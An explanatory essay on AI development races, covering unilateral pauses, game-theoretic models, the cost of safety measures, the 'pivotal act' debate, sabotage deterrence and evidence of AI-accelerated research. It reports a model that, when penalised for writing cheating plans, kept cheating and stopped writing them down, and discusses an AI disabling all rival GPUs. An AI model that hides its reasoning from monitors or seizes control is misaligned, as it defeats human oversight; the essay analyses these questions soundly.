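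Nobody has a good estimate of p. In laboratory games, followers respond only modestly to a player who goes first, and unlike an AI developer's rivals, they can't win customers by refusing to follow. The actual value of p would depend on who paused and why. A market leader that published alarming test results would probably influence its rivals more than a struggling company that might have had to stop anyway for lack of money.

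### A pause that ends if nobody follows

A company can stop racing without giving up for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the better version, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stops its largest training runs and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. Its researchers move to alignment work and existing products instead of losing their jobs. The company invites others to join the pause and resumes training if they don't stop.

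In Irving's version, a pause adds less risk if others don't follow. Suppose the careful company rejoins the race slightly behind after a short pause, and the risk becomes 21 percent instead of 25. With the other figures unchanged, the pause lowers the total risk if the chance that others follow is greater than about 6 percent, or one in 16. Work on products also brings in revenue, so the company has less reason to fear bankruptcy during the pause.

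The 21 percent figure is plausible only for a short pause. A company with a one-month lead that stops for three months returns about two months behind, which may be hard to make up. But a pause of a few days would give rivals little time to respond. Because leads are a few months at most, the company might have to choose a pause of about a month or two and announce its length in advance.

A pause with an end date also gives rivals a better reason to join than a permanent one. If the careful company promises to stop for good whatever happens, a rival can take its customers and still enjoy the extra safety, as country 2 did in Hoel's climate treaty example. If the pause will end unless the others join, a rival that values a shared pause has to join to keep it going.

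Irving and Alexander also disagree about what companies will agree to. Irving doubts that it is easier to get a company to promise to pause if its rivals do than to get it to pause first. Such a promise, Irving argues, commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing and why, which companies seldom like to do. A company that goes first can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. The objection has some force, but it also applies to Irving's plan, because after two months somebody has to decide whether a rival that has postponed one training run counts as having followed.

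Lifland recommends a similar sequence for the United States. It would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The United States has more room to pause than a single company does, because its lead over China is longer than most companies' leads over one another.

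### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

How rivals respond to a pause depends on what they want. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each company does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer a shared pause to a shared race. In an *assurance game*, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Neither wants to cheat on a shared pause, but each has to trust that the other will stop.

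The same risk figures show where the boundary lies. Let D be what a company would lose in a catastrophe, and let G be what it would gain by racing while its rival was paused. Suppose both companies accept that the risk is 5 percent if both pause, 20 percent if both race and 25 percent if one races alone. Leaving other profits aside, the company's outcomes are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
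| Company pauses | −0.05D | −0.25D |
| Company races | G − 0.25D | −0.20D |

If the rival races, the company should race too. If the rival pauses, the company should also pause as long as

G < 0.20D

This is then an assurance game, but if G is larger, it is a prisoner's dilemma. For a company that would lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, the boundary between the two games is $200 billion. If racing alone would bring it $100 billion, it would rather pause if its rival did too, but at $300 billion it would race even if its rival paused.

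Beliefs about the danger therefore matter as much as money. If the company thinks that racing alone adds only 2 percentage points of risk, the boundary drops from $200 billion to $20 billion. Two companies with the same finances can be in different games because one is more worried. A company can't lose more than it owns, but executives who take seriously the chance that everyone, including them, could die may put D much higher.

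In an assurance game, it may be enough for each company to see that the other has stopped. If G is $100 billion in the example, the company should pause once it thinks the chance that its rival pauses is above one in three. Embedded evaluators could provide that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, evaluators would only confirm that the rival was cheating, so the companies would need a law or a penalty that made racing alone less profitable. The ozone treaty's trade bans similarly made it less profitable for countries to stay out of the treaty.

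There is some weak evidence that the AI companies are in an assurance game. Several of their leaders backed Amodei's proposal within a day, and well over a thousand employees asked for a way to slow down together. But a company can publicly support a slowdown without giving anything up, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also say it wanted everyone to slow down. OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence too, because OpenAI had to repair its safeguards whatever its rivals did. A company that turned down a profitable training run because its rivals had done the same would be much better evidence.

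### Is a careful company part of the danger?

Some of Alexander's critics object to Plan C on moral grounds, whatever the probabilities. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the plan is the same as racing until the very last stage. A company that believes in the plan, he says, builds powerful AI as fast as possible because it considers itself one of the good ones, just as an openly nationalistic company does.

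Buterin applies a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. If every developer that thinks itself careful follows Plan C, they all race, and the lead each one hopes for may never appear. Developers in China can reason the same way about American companies. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, because the company with the most favorable view of its own safety will be the last to stop.

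*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that a pause including governments is still the first choice, and a pact among the most careful companies the second. Alexander does not believe that the better side should surrender when negotiations fail. A country can want to abolish nuclear weapons without giving up its own while its enemies keep theirs, and a person can hate war without asking Ukrainians to desert their army.

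Pace offers two different comparisons. In the first, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia plans to overthrow it before they do, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. The government would be unlikely to reward the militia for its good intentions. In the second, any country that fires more than 100 nuclear weapons causes human extinction, and one country stockpiles them only because another has started to.

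These analogies differ in whether the careful company's own product could cause the disaster. Ukraine's army doesn't threaten to destroy Ukraine, but a careful developer, like a careless one, might lose control of its AI. In the illustrative figures, the careful company lowers the risk from 25 to 20 percent by staying in the race, while a shared pause would lower it to 5 percent. Alexander's comparisons fit the first of these reductions and Pace's fit the second. If a company suspects its own AI would be about as dangerous as its rivals', it can't expect to lower the risk much by staying in the race, so even a small chance that rivals would follow its pause would be enough to justify stopping.

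## Proposals for one developer to remove the danger from advanced AI

A pause by one company does little if its rivals carry on, so some researchers have looked for ways that a single developer could protect everyone. The proposals range from working out how to build very capable AI safely and sharing the method, which is the mildest, to using the developer's own AI to stop all other developers, which is the most drastic.

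### Alignment as a best-shot good

In 2016 AI Impacts treated the technical problem of making AI safe as a best-shot good, but only "in isolation" and for a future in which governments lead AI development. It expected a serious attempt at a solution only if those governments were not racing. A government that fears losing a race may skip the safety work, so solving even this technical problem depends on some restraint.

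A published alignment method makes an AI system safer only if the system's developer uses it, just as a software patch protects only the computers it is installed on. Once an asteroid has been deflected onto a safe course, by contrast, nobody has to do anything more.

In the earlier example, five developers each have a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. Suppose one of them discovers and publishes a method that cuts this chance to 0.4 percent.

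| Developers using the method | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 18.5% |
| The inventor alone | 15.4% |
| Three | 8.9% |
| Four | 5.5% |
| All five | 2.0% |

If the inventor alone uses the method, the danger falls by only about a sixth. If four of the five developers use it, the fifth accounts for about 70 percent of the remaining risk. Any newcomer that doesn't use it adds another 4 percent risk.

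### Why rivals would adopt a safety method

The cost test also applies to this decision. Let s be the reduction in a developer's own chance of causing a disaster, and L what the developer would lose in one. Let v be any commercial gain from a safer product, and t the cost of the method, including delays and weaker performance. A self-interested developer adopts the method if

sL + v > t

In the example, s is 3.6 percentage points. If a disaster would cost the developer $100 billion and v is zero, the method is worth $3.6 billion a year to it. The developer would therefore pay $1 billion for the method, but would refuse to use it if that delayed its next model and lost it $10 billion in sales. Yet if the disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, the same method is worth $360 billion a year to the world as a whole.

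Some alignment methods have earned developers more than they cost. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the technique partly for safety. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Other developers soon copied the technique because it made better products, just as countries bought solar panels once they were cheap.

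### What safety measures cost in 2025 and 2026

Some protections against misuse now need little extra computing. In early 2025 Anthropic tested *classifiers*, separate models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. The classifiers cut the success rate of automated attempts to get past a model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent, but increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24 percent. In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version that added only about 1 percent.

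Filtering a model's training data can also take little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material related to biological weapons using less than 1 percent of the computing power that training required, and found no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material had a more visible drawback, because it lowered the model's score on hacking, a skill that defenders also want.

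Outside evaluation costs little money but exposes a developer's secrets. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to produce METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

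Measures that take time or limit a model's performance are harder for a developer to adopt alone. OpenAI's second pause lasted about 11 days, and Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing the plans down. They suggested leaving the model's reasoning unpolished so that people could monitor it, even if this made the product somewhat worse, and called the loss a "monitorability tax". A company that accepts this tradeoff may lose customers to one that doesn't.

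These examples concern current models, and most are about misuse or monitoring. Nobody knows how much time and money it would take to align a system far more capable than people. If it takes almost none, publishing the method may be nearly enough. If it delays a developer by six months when leads are only a few months long, most developers will use the method only if their rivals must as well. Governments would then need a common rule, a way to check compliance, and some penalty for developers outside the rule, like the ozone treaty's trade bans.

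Better figures would help show which situation developers are in. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer divides its computing power. If every developer reported how it divides its computing power and listed safety work separately, outsiders could see how much each one devotes to safety.

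### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that sharing a method would be enough. He argued in 2022 that the first developer of a safe and very capable AI would have to perform a *pivotal act*, a single large intervention that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. The argument has four steps:

1. **Others will catch up.** AI chips are everywhere and methods keep improving. Yudkowsky expects five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leader.
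2. **Caution by the leader only delays this.** A weak, safe AI does nothing to stop a careless company from building a strong one.
3. **Somebody therefore has to stop the others.** Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that train most AI systems. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.
4. **Only a dangerous AI could do it.** A system strong enough to destroy every GPU could also do immense harm, so its alignment has to work the first time anyone uses it at full strength.

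Yudkowsky would accept an AI that removed the danger from advanced AI if its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50%, because he considers the alternative worse. He thinks developers are nowhere near meeting even this standard.

The spread of hacking ability supports the first step, since open models caught up with Mythos Preview in months rather than two years. The third step is much more doubtful because it assumes that no law or agreement could restrain the other developers in time, and that one company's AI could succeed against governments with armies.

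Gentler methods may also change the situation. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post about whether to seek an international halt or make the race safer, suggests that a frightening demonstration or better coordination tools might be enough. For example, an AI that helped inspectors verify a treaty would not need the power to destroy anyone's chips, though governments would still have to sign the treaty.

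### How the plan changes rivals' behaviour

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build an unsafe system if the world lets them. But Critch rejects the conclusion that the leading developer should stop them by force. Before that developer had an AI capable of doing so, it would probably have other AIs with surprising abilities. It could show these to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

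Critch also argues that humanity should develop ways to disable the hardware of a runaway AI, but that the teams building advanced AI should not be the ones to develop or control them.

Even planning a pivotal act could do harm. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, and other institutions would be reluctant to work with it. Employees might begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could shut them down. People who left would take news of the plan with them, and rivals would fear for their property and perhaps their lives. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES, 2020) had already listed unsafe development races among the social conditions that could lead to an AI catastrophe.

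The earlier game with two companies shows how this fear makes a race more likely. With $1 trillion to lose in a catastrophe and $100 billion to gain by racing alone, each company should pause if it thinks its rival has more than a one in three chance of pausing.

Now suppose that the winner of a race will shut the loser down, destroying a business worth $300 billion. A company that pauses while its rival races is sure to lose that sum. If both race, each has an even chance of losing it. Leaving everything else unchanged, a company's outcomes in billions of dollars are:

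| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | −50 | −550 |
| Company races | −150 | −350 |

The company should now pause only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. Both companies still prefer a shared pause to a shared race, but they need far more trust to reach it. A state that expected to lose its independence if it lost the race would need to be almost certain that its rival had stopped.

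Critch's follow-up essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes reaching safety through many smaller acts by different people and institutions. This takes more coordination, but no single actor has to take such an extreme risk. The plan may be too slow if Yudkowsky is right about how soon others will catch up.

Critch wrote in 2022 that successful developers such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to favour pivotal acts. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* interprets Anthropic's strategy as staying at the frontier to influence policy, and racing to build roughly human-level AI that can help align stronger systems. But a company preparing a pivotal act could look much the same from the outside, so a rival government may assume that Anthropic is preparing one.

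### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might not wait to see what the leading developer does. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would sabotage any rival that seemed about to achieve AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed the AI data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

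A worried state would probably start by spying on the project. It could then use covert cyberattacks to corrupt training runs, and later attack the data centres' power supply or cooling more openly. As a last resort it could bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already in roughly this position. They want to make the situation more stable by building data centres far from cities, agreeing on the steps of escalation and allowing inspections. If they are right, an open attempt at a pivotal act would provoke an attack before the AI was ready.

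For sabotage to work, the rival has to detect the attempt and respond before it succeeds. If detection takes d months, preparing and carrying out the response takes r, and the project needs τ months to reach dominance, then

d + r < τ

A state that needs four months to discover a project and two more to disrupt it has plenty of time if the project takes 18 months, but it would be a month too late if AI researchers cut the project to five months.

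Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that a breakthrough in methods could leave few visible signs, so a state might miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney pointed out that a missile launch is a much clearer signal than gradual progress in AI. If a project has spare data centres and copies of its work, sabotage may also do no more than delay it.

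Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that AI companies are easy to spy on, and that nuclear deterrence has worked without perfectly clear thresholds. They think the most important warning sign is a project that hands AI research over to AI systems, with people barely involved. Sabotage can also work without permanently stopping such a project, if it makes the attempt unattractive or gives states time to negotiate.

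The Anthropic study gives both sides some support. Rival governments did not need spies to learn that the company might soon cross its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because it said so in its stock market filing. But even with eleven weeks of access that no foreign government would get, METR could not say precisely how fast the company was progressing. A government deciding whether to bomb a data centre might have much weaker evidence.

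The threat of sabotage also creates the reverse of the problem with solar geoengineering. If disrupting AI projects takes few resources, the most frightened state can limit how fast everyone develops AI. Mistaken attacks also become more likely as more states gain the ability to carry them out. If four states could each attack, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a project dangerous enough to attack, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 19 percent. One such attack between nuclear powers could start a war.

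### Can one developer get far enough ahead?

A pivotal act requires a lead that no rival can close in time, and the most plausible source of such a lead is AI that speeds up AI research. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

That estimate is very uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. One explanation is that the measure understates Anthropic's earlier progress, and another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do, according to Bot Mutiny. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current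 acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed.

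A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

1. **Better methods are only part of progress.** Models also improve because developers train them with more computing power. If only the methods are speeding up, they must be improving about two to three times as fast.
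2. **Researchers are only part of finding methods.** They also need computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times.
3. **Discoveries get harder.** After months of faster progress, the easiest ideas are gone, so the same pace takes even more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure, though people often misjudge their own productivity. If the acceleration kept compounding, superintelligence would arrive within a year, by a simple extrapolation. Cotra considers this projection naive, but sees the report as the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

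Others had expected less acceleration. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered a fourfold gain very unlikely, but published this before METR's findings. Mowshowitz (2026) was less surprised, and notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer once the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. People who followed only public releases could reasonably have concluded that progress was steady apart from one jump at Mythos.

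### The case against a runaway lead

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives AI less of the credit. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and this adds to progress too. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress in methods is proportional to

(labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research computing)⁰·⁴⁵

Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if research computing stays fixed, but only twice as much if research computing also doubles. Taking the extra computing power into account, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain its result, but experiments also use computing power.

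O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, likewise argues that faster researchers will have to wait for chips, electricity and clean data. This would limit a runaway lead and make any lead easier for others to notice and restrict, because data centres are harder to hide than ideas. Observers disagreed about acceleration before the new figures appeared. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes some who expect rapid acceleration and others who see AI research tools as an ordinary extension of existing software.

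Faster research at one company widens its lead only if its rivals don't speed up as well. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and then works at twice its old pace for a year.

| Follower's pace | Gap after a year, in months of work at the old pace | Time the follower needs to close that gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 18 months |
| 1.5 times the old pace | 12 | 8 months |
| Twice the old pace | 6 | 3 months |

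If the follower keeps up, the leader's head start halves from six months to three. A decisive lead requires conditions closer to those in the first row, where the follower has no access to comparable AI researchers. That could happen if the leader kept its best models internal and protected their weights and its methods. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report suggests that rivals could copy some of what Anthropic has learned. OpenAI also overtook Anthropic on key hacking tests within months of the Mythos announcement.

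Even the first row might not be enough for a pivotal act. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, mostly on computers. Disabling every rival project would mean defeating security services and perhaps armies, with no chance to practise beforehand. The evidence from 2026 makes a large lead more plausible than it was a year earlier, but it doesn't show that any company has one or could use it to disable its rivals.

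### Harm to everyone else

A pivotal act could do other countries great harm even if it worked, whereas a successful asteroid deflection would do them almost none. Destroying GPUs would ruin businesses and research that had nothing to do with dangerous AI, and a state under attack might retaliate. One company, or whoever controlled it, would also have shown that it could overrule every government in the world. These harms belong in h, the term an actor leaves out of its own cost test.

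Suppose an AI catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, and that its chance is 20 percent if everyone races and 5 percent after a pivotal act. Let a be the chance that the developer or its government then keeps power permanently, and suppose this counts as a loss of 60. Leaving out the other damage, the act reduces the expected loss if

5 + 60a < 20

The chance of a permanent seizure of power must therefore be below 25 percent. For someone who counts such a regime as 90, nearly as bad as a catastrophe, the limit would be about 17 percent. In either case, a shared pause with the same 5 percent risk would be better than the act, because it gives nobody that power.

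People who expect a race to end in disaster reach a different answer. If the chance of catastrophe were 90 percent and no shared pause were possible, the act would reduce the expected loss from 90 to 65 even if a seizure of power were certain. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Critch is therefore about how dangerous the race is and whether governments can still stop it, although Critch would also object to the threat of force.

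The developer is badly placed to judge such a proposal. Its leaders may see their own power as a benefit, or at least trust themselves to give it up. If several companies could act, the one most confident in its own AI and motives would probably go first, as in the unilateralist's curse. That company would also have a reason to keep its plans secret, so the people best able to correct its judgment would not hear about the plans in time.

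Putting a government in charge would make the decision more accountable within one country, but would not protect other countries. To keep governments from seizing the benefits, AI Impacts suggested a treaty that would require safety measures and share those benefits, supported by a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons. The nuclear taboo grew partly because rival governments understood what a nuclear war would do to them. A similar taboo for AI would have to form much faster, while companies and governments still disagree about how serious the danger is.
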